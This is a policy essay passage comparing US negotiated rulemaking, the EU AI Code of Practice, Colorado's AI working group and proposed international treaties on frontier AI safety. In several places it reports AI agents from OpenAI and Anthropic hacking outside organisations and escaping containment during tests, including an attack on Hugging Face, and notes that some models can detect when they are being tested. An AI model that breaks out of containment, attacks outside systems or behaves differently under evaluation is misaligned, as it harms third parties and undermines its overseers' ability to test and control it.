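4. The committee, normally of no more than 25 people, meets in public with an impartial facilitator. The agency has a seat too, with the same rights and responsibilities as the other members under the U.S. Code's *5 U.S.C. § 566*.
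5. The members try to reach consensus. The text of the act published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) defines this as unanimous agreement among the interests represented, unless the committee chooses another definition. If they fail, the agency writes the draft itself.
6. The agency publishes the draft for comment and issues the final rule. Opponents can still challenge it in court, where it gets no extra deference for having been negotiated.

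If the committee must decide unanimously, a safety group with one seat could stop the committee from approving a weak audit rule, but the agency could still issue the rule. The same would be true of a developer with one seat that opposed a strict rule.

The agency is supposed to use the committee's text as far as the law allows. But the act does not require it to publish a rule just because the committee proposed it, according to *Negotiated Rulemaking Act* from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that serviced student loans complained that the Education Department had not kept an official's promise to follow any consensus. A federal appeals court ruled that the act did not make the promise enforceable, and doubted that the official should have made it.

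The court had a good reason, since an agency that must adopt whatever the industry accepts has given up its job of regulating. But the parties then risk negotiating an agreement that never becomes law, as happened to the European public service unions.

### Did negotiation save time and prevent lawsuits?

The lawyer Philip Harter made the best-known case for negotiated rulemaking in a 1982 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). In ordinary rulemaking, companies and campaigners expect to end up in court, so they take extreme positions and hide what they would accept. Harter thought that if they met face to face, they could say which points mattered most and trade away the others. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) recounts that he expected this to reduce conflict, make rulemaking faster and cheaper, and produce better rules that people would more readily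 accept.

Cary Coglianese, a public policy scholar then at Harvard, checked two of these claims against the record of the EPA, the agency that had used the procedure most. Its negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, two or three months less than the average of about three years for its rules in general. Six of the 12 negotiated rules (50%) ended up in court, compared with about 26% of EPA rules overall.

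Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation creates new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat, what the committee's text means and whether the agency has followed it. In 1991, for example, oil companies, ethanol producers, environmental groups and state officials agreed on rules for cleaner petrol. Ethanol producers then decided that the deal would reduce their sales and lobbied the White House for better terms. The EPA later added a requirement that favoured ethanol, the oil industry sued, and a federal court struck the requirement down in 1995.

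Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. Harter calculated that the EPA's negotiated rules took an average of 751 days, about a third less than usual. Harter also separated lawsuits over the substance of a rule from those filed for other reasons, and argued that negotiation had settled most of the substantive disputes. Coglianese rejected the recount and accused Harter of ignoring basic standards of empirical research.

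Twelve rules are too few to settle this. If each had a 26% chance of a lawsuit, six or more would end up in court by chance about 6% of the time. So the figures are fairly good evidence that negotiation did not prevent lawsuits, and weaker evidence that it caused them. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate. If it picked those on which agreement looked likely, as the act encourages, the record should have been better than average and so reflects worse on negotiation, though it reflects less badly if the agency picked the most contentious rules.

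Negotiation does better on other measures. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein conclude from a two-phase study of EPA rulemakings that negotiation was better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. They also found that it increased legitimacy, which they define as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it. A frontier AI rule could score well on that measure even if people outside the committee disliked it. Still, the gain in information would help a government regulating frontier AI.

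Agencies now use the procedure only occasionally, except for the Education Department, which Congress requires to negotiate most of its rules on student aid. In November 2025 one of the department's committees agreed on how to apply new limits on student loans, including a definition of the professional degrees that qualify for a higher limit. The definition left out nursing, and nurses' organisations protested.

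No federal agency could use the procedure for frontier safety without a new law, because an agency needs the power to issue a rule before it can negotiate one. Public meetings would also be awkward, because some test results have to stay secret.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But it doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how safe a model must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides much of that detail. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls the code the world's first major effort to translate high-level AI safety principles into practice.

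The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to chair or vice-chair four working groups and write the Code. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The roughly 1,000 participants included developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. They could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission.

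The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They finished on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the act's deadline of May 2. If they had failed altogether, the Commission could have written common rules itself from August.

Participants did not vote on the text, so most of them were consulted but did not negotiate. Developers had a stronger position than a consumer group, for example, because they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code is of little use unless the companies it covers sign it, so the experts had to consider whether developers would accept the text.

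### What changed in the safety chapter

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits feedback with "substantial changes" and asks for more feedback. It lists 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final text has ten. The experts merged some commitments, so the change was smaller than the numbers suggest.

The biggest dispute over the safety chapter was about which risks it should cover. The second draft required every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess five risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the experts were changing a decision the legislature had already made.

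The final text still names only four risks that every such developer must assess, and discrimination is not one of them. But developers must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, welcomed the provisions on fundamental rights in a statement to the IAPP for its article *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He added that developers had "obtained important concessions", so they had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

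The final chapter on frontier safety requires more than most of the voluntary agreements do. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days.

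However, each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments. The AI Office can question that judgement, but the Code sets no common limit for it to apply.

### The complaint about privileged access

Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, the first on October 23, 2024. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU.

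Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleges that, near the end of the process, a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If that is right, the other participants were commenting on an outdated draft.

Before the complaint, the Commission had defended the workshops in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), explaining that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, who would discuss its contents in the workshops as well as in the working groups. This is a reasonable argument for asking developers whether a test is feasible, but it does not justify showing them a text that others cannot see, because safety researchers could also have judged whether a proposed change made a test useless.

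The two campaign groups also alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting process. They said the Commission had not responded to their complaint, so they took it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

Lobbying papers and successive drafts show what companies wanted and what changed, but they don't prove that the lobbying caused the changes. The experts may have dropped a measure because it was impractical. The complaint would have been easier to answer if the Commission had published minutes of every workshop and given everyone each new draft at the same time.

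### Who signed, and what a signature means

Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. xAI must therefore prove in some other way that it complies with the act's rules on transparency and copyright.

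Signing the Code does not create the developer's main legal duties, and refusing does not remove them. The AI Act binds Meta as much as Google. The difference is in how each proves compliance, as European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out:

| | A developer that signs | A developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By other adequate means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's |
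| What the AI Office focuses on | Whether it keeps to the Code | Whether its own measures satisfy the act |
| Likely scrutiny | Lighter, because its methods are known | More requests for information and for access to models |
| How it can leave | At any time, though the act still applies | Not applicable |

In this clever arrangement, the legislature passed the duty, and experts and companies worked out the detail. A company that disliked the detail could propose its own method, but it still had to meet the duty. Even a company that refuses to sign has to explain its approach by reference to the Code. The penalty for not signing is therefore mostly paperwork and attention, which Meta evidently considered acceptable.

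A weakness of this arrangement is that a developer that dislikes a stricter test could decline to sign an updated Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but each new version applies only to the signatories that sign it. The original AI Act would have let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, though it was unclear how this would affect companies that had not signed. An amendment in force since July 2026 replaced that provision. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission now assesses whether a code covers the act's obligations and publishes its view.

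### The first test of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations, but the Commission decides whether to act.

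The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's supervision before August as very cooperative.

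OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests from the AI Office after their agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A company can choose how little to disclose voluntarily, but the AI Office could follow up with a formal request because the Code was backed by law.

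On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or possibly January. It had not done so by December 6. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

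The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but a hacking exercise that accidentally reaches the internet may not count as that. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument against the companies, that they had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission's guidelines support this argument, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

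If the companies win this argument, the most detailed safety rules in force anywhere will have little effect on the stage at which the two incidents occurred. No change to the Code could fix this, because the experts who write the detail of a law cannot widen its scope. The important bargaining over internal models would have to happen in the legislature.

A fine could also cause friction with the United States. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

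### Colorado's working group

Colorado's negotiators dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed a broad law on the subject. Technology companies said it would drive developers out of the state. A task force tried to fix the law in time for the 2025 session, but few participants backed the result. Two competing bills then failed in a special session, largely over liability, and legislators postponed the law's start date from February to the end of June 2026.

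In October 2025 Polis chose a new working group. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes business and technology groups on one side and civil-rights and labour groups on the other, with members from education as well. Loren Furman, head of the state's chamber of commerce, was a member. The group met in private and announced a unanimous agreement five months later.

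Suppose a bank used software to reject someone's loan application. Under the agreement, the bank would have to give clear notice that it used the software, and explain the software's role within 30 days of the rejection. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision, but the bank would have to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The software's developer would have to warn the bank about known risks and unsuitable uses.

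Companies got several protections in return. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and individuals could not sue. A company would have 90 days to fix a violation before it faced a penalty. Developers and the businesses using their systems would each be liable only for their own share of the fault, which settled the issue over which the special-session bills had failed. A developer would not be at fault if a customer used the system in a way the developer had not intended.

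A 90-day grace period makes some sense for a badly worded notice. It would work poorly for frontier safety, because a developer could release a dangerous model and replace it with another before the period ended.

The group's agreement was a proposal for a bill to replace the 2024 law. It had no legal force, and legislators could still change it. Furman expected some changes but hoped that most of the fundamentals would survive, "because it's taken a lot to get to this point". The proposal would also require the attorney general to write detailed rules by the end of 2026, so part of the dispute would move to the attorney general's rulemaking.

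### The three processes compared

| | US negotiated rulemaking | EU Code of Practice | Colorado working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of seats | Usually up to 25 members; the agency must balance the interests and takes a seat itself | 13 independent experts wrote the text; about 1,000 participants commented; developers had extra workshops | The governor picked members from business, technology, education, civil-rights and labour groups |
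| Decision rule | Consensus, normally unanimity | The experts decided; the Commission and member states then judged the result adequate | All members agreed |
| Time taken | About 2.8 years to a final EPA rule, by Coglianese's count | Just over nine months to a final text | Five months to a proposal |
| Fallback if talks failed | The agency writes the rule | The Commission could write common rules | The 2024 law takes effect |
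| Legal force | Binding once the agency issues it | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with a binding law | None unless the legislature acts |

The times measure different things. The American figure is the time taken to reach a rule that companies must obey, while Colorado's group had only a proposal after five months. The EU had already spent three years passing the AI Act before the experts began work on the Code.

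Colorado's fallback was unusually clear. Every member of the group knew what the 2024 law required and when it would start, so the companies could work out how a failure would affect them. In the EU, developers had to guess what the Commission would write if the experts failed. An American agency's fallback depends on who runs the agency, so a company that expects a friendlier administration after the next election may prefer to let the talks drag on.

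A strict fallback only works if the parties believe it will take effect. Colorado's legislators had already postponed their law once, so companies could reasonably hope for a second delay. The civil-rights and labour groups had to consider that possibility too, which may explain why they accepted weaker rights of appeal than the 2024 law seemed to promise.

The balance of seats mattered less than one would expect from the formal rules. In the EU, developers had no vote but still won concessions because the Code needed their signatures. Civil society would have had similar leverage if, for example, the Commission could not have approved the Code until a panel of independent safety researchers and consumer groups had published an assessment and the Commission had answered each objection. The panel would not have needed a veto, because developers could not have gotten the legal certainty they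 wanted until it had seen the final text.

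## Can an international forum produce binding rules?

An international forum has no power over companies, unlike the governments for which negotiators in Washington, Brussels and Denver drafted rules. Usually the most it can produce is a treaty, which binds the states that accept it. Each of those states must then use its own law to bind companies.

### From a treaty to a company's duties

Suppose thirty governments agree on a treaty that requires an outside audit of every frontier model. A state that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes on the full duties only when it ratifies, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote.

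Even if the United States joined 29 other countries in a treaty requiring audits of AI developers, Google would probably not be legally required to undergo one. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty duty does not become domestic law unless the treaty was meant to have that effect or Congress passes a statute. If Congress did nothing, the United States would be violating the treaty even though Google had broken no law.

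The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without waiting for any of them to ratify. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 ordered all states to pass laws to keep terrorists from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could in principle order every state to make developers contain dangerous models. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

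Companies and campaigners normally attend treaty talks as observers. They can speak and submit papers but cannot vote, and governments can move the real bargaining into sessions closed to observers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), where employers and workers vote on the text, is a rare exception.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law more than catastrophic accidents. But a treaty on frontier safety would probably face the same difficulties as the Convention.

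Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, interviewed people involved in the talks and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, although the United States had no vote. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but governments wrote the text in a separate drafting group open only to states. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for this arrangement.

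Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster and that states, whose positions had been leaking, would speak more frankly in it. Outside representatives received drafts but had little time to comment, and they could not easily consult their own members because the group's documents were classified. Civil society groups still won some changes, including a duty on states to assess AI's effects on human rights. Companies had little need to lobby once a July 2023 draft made clear that the treaty would place no new duties directly on them, and far fewer of their representatives came to the meetings after that.

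The negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted companies covered unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept duties only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. American officials did want the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services, but the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree. Each side got the exemption it wanted, so the treaty is weak on both companies and security services.

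The treaty's final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every party to "address risks" from private companies. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The treaty does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models, so the treaty might not have applied unless, for example, the attack exposed personal data.

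The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By October 23, 2026, it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needed ratification by three member countries and one other signatory. If all four ratified it on December 15, it would take effect on April 1, 2027.

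Even after it takes effect, the convention would be hard to enforce against a government. Parties report on their progress within two years and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No court can penalise them. Every party must accept an amendment, and any party can leave on three months' notice, whereas the ILO's platform convention binds states for ten years. But the treaty requires each party to set up an independent body to oversee compliance, so a willing government could make the rules enforceable at home.

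The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio, because governments can improve their reputation by signing it before they have to change much. European negotiators kept it flexible because they thought a mild treaty with many members would achieve more than a strict one with few, and their own companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway. But countries have been slow to ratify it. Negotiators largely exempted companies to get the United States to sign, yet Hoxtell considers American ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

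### The forums now at work

Apart from the convention, the main forums in 2026 mostly let governments talk about AI or recommend rules for it.

| Forum | Mandate | Who takes part | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss AI's benefits, risks and oversight | All 193 UN members, with companies, civil society and researchers | None |
| September leaders' call | Urge testing and common standards; ask UN members to explore a new institution | 22 leaders at its launch; open to others | None |
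| G7 | Coordinate the policies of seven rich democracies | Seven governments and the EU; developers came as guests in June | None, but its members can legislate |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and warn each other of incidents | Two governments | None announced |
| UN Security Council | Keep international peace and security | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Can bind all UN members |

At the UN's first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, every member state could discuss AI with companies and campaigners. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that worries mainly about being left behind will not give up much for a treaty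 that only restricts AI, so a safety treaty might also have to offer access to technology to win wide support. The UN has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

On September 21, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

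The leaders want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The text does not define the thresholds or create the institution.

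In a speech to the UN General Assembly the next day, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That makes American membership of a UN agency very unlikely for now, but the administration still dealt with China directly. On September 25 the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

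If an American developer's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call over the US-China hotline might persuade Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. But after the announcement neither government had explained what counted as an incident or who would make the call, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump also ruled out sharing advances in AI, because the United States was far ahead. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to limit their developers to prevent them.

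Developers came closest to the decision-makers at the G7 summit at Evian in June, where executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate with other democracies. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Two weeks later, Brookings was still urging them to take up the proposal. It would exclude China from the start, which might make agreement easier but would not reduce the fear of a race with Chinese developers.

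China is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to set it up. Speakers at a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

### Standards without a treaty

A standards body could have real force without a treaty if national regulators adopted its rules and countries that ignored them lost business. The Financial Action Task Force, the G7's body against money laundering, works this way. It wrote its first recommendations in 1990 and began publicly listing uncooperative countries in 2000. Its process has five steps:

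1. Its members agree on recommendations, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are.
2. Each country puts them into its own law.
3. Assessors from other countries examine the law and whether it works in practice.
4. A country with serious gaps agrees to a plan for fixing them and goes on a public "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", and the Task Force asks other countries to take measures against them.
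5. Banks elsewhere make extra checks on customers from a listed country, charge them more or stop dealing with them.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. But North Korea has stayed on the black list for years without reforming. Some governments have also used the recommendations as an excuse to harass charities, so an AI standards body would need a way for civil society groups to complain when a government used a safety rule against its critics.

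The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does the same kind of work without a blacklist. Central banks from ten rich countries, known as the G10, set it up in 1974. Its standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. After the 2008 financial crisis, it told banks to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A large bank normally needs at least $7 billion in its strongest form of capital for every $100 billion of assets, weighted by risk.

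Most major countries adopted the main rules, since investors and other regulators distrust a bank that falls short of them. But the committee's peer reviews can embarrass a powerful member without compelling it to comply. In 2014 the committee judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty. Neither the EU nor the United States had the last part of the package in force by the committee's target date of January 2023.

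For frontier AI, an international body might write a standard for keeping a model contained during tests. National regulators would inspect developers, assessors from other countries would inspect the regulators, and members would bar the sale of models from any country that failed its inspection. Similarly, ports inspect ships from countries outside the Maritime Labour Convention.

Market exclusion works better for enforcing rules that cost developers little. Suppose a developer makes $8 billion a year in profit, a quarter of it in the participating countries. Being shut out would cost it $2 billion a year. It would pay $200 million a year for inspections to avoid that, but it would rather lose the market than accept a delay that cost it $3 billion. The participating countries could therefore probably secure audits and incident reports but not a long slowdown.

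The finance model would also be hard to apply to the United States. Small countries fear the grey list because they need access to dollars and to large foreign banks. The United States, however, is home to most of the leading AI developers, and few governments would dare to blacklist it. A standards body without American support could still discipline developers elsewhere, but it would have trouble disciplining the leading American ones.

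### Treaties with inspectors

A treaty could go further and limit how developers train models, including models they never sell. Two proposals from 2025 show how different such treaties could be.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Auditors would examine any model whose training computation exceeded a threshold, along with how its developer protects against theft and manages risk. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

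This treaty would not restrict most AI research, and several countries already have institutes that could start the work. However, inspectors would depend on the goodwill of the government they were inspecting. On October 11, 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A treaty would have to treat such a block as a breach and attach consequences that even the United States would want to avoid. The pause also relies on auditors recognising an unacceptable risk, although some models can detect when they are being tested.

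The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, drafted a much stricter treaty because it expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless developers stop in time. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so developers could not train even models much smaller than today's. People could keep using existing models.

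Inspectors would enforce the ban mainly by keeping track of AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. The two limits fit together. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. A cheat would therefore need far more chips, which are expensive and use enough electricity to attract notice.

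Ideas would be much harder to police. A researcher with a small computer could discover how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation, and the same hidden cluster would then need only six months to match a model at the limit. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and scientists would lose much of their freedom to publish.

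Under the draft, members would keep AI chips from countries that refused to join. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centres. Readers who share MIRI's view of the danger may find this proportionate, but others may think a treaty that permits attacks on a nuclear-armed state is more dangerous than the models it bans. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

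The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on safety tests. Scholefield and colleagues trust tests enough to let development continue, while MIRI would limit chips and research because it does not expect tests to give enough warning. Better tests would strengthen the case for Scholefield and colleagues' milder treaty.

About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request on October 13, for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks, which an inspector could check without judging how intelligent the model was. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign and has blamed the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering. That is not much of an objection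 to a containment standard, which would also help against poor engineering.

### Start with the willing, or wait for Washington and Beijing?

Stubb and Støre began without the two leading powers and hope to win them over. Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it belongs to the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* reports that Støre would also like the G7 and G20 to take up the idea.

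The International Atomic Energy Agency would be an awkward model for an AI agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, but the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept them only voluntarily. An AI agency with the same exemption for leading powers could require inspections in almost every country except the United States and China.

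The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent for starting early. It banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had agreed to help pay for substitutes. But the United States, one of the largest producers, had supported the treaty from the beginning.

An AI treaty without the leading powers would cover far less of the industry. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Countries that joined could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets. They would also have some power over the chip supply, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most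 advanced chips. Withholding those machines to enforce a safety treaty would be drastic and would invite retaliation from Washington.

Countries willing to sign a treaty could wait years for the leading powers to join, because a government that thinks it is winning has little reason to negotiate, as Trump's refusal to share advances suggests. The Council of Europe's experience also suggests that weakening a text to please a reluctant power is unwise, since that power may still fail to ratify it. Those who would rather wait argue that a treaty without the leading powers will frighten careful developers without affecting the dangerous training runs. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific issues.

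The willing countries could draft standards for containment and incident reports now, apply them at home, and leave limits on training until the United States and China are ready to talk. This would give the two powers tested standards to sign up to or copy, but it would not slow the race in the meantime.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, thinks even this effort is misdirected. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Spielkamp argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. This is a good reason not to let treaty talks delay a prosecution, but enforcement is less useful to countries whose courts can't reach any leading developer's staff or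 property.

### Delegates or witnesses?

Developers are becoming more involved in international talks on AI. They joined the lunch at Evian, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google sit alongside heads of state on a UN-backed commission launched in July, though it deals mainly with access to technology. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained at the General Assembly that a few technology companies were bypassing the UN and running "a race with no ethical boundaries".

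Other treaties have dealt with industry in opposite ways. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, and its official guidelines recommend meeting companies only when necessary and in public. The Montreal Protocol uses technical panels that include engineers from the companies concerned, who know which substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals work, but governments still make the decisions.

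Frontier AI is closer to the ozone case, because negotiators need developers to explain how an escape happened or to say whether a test is practical. A developer with a vote could block a test that its own model would fail. Developers could give the same information as witnesses without a vote, and campaigners and independent researchers could see it and reply.

But witnesses can also keep quiet, and an international forum usually cannot make a company produce documents, although its member governments can. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers that sell models in Europe, and a treaty could let it share the relevant findings with other countries' regulators under confidentiality rules.
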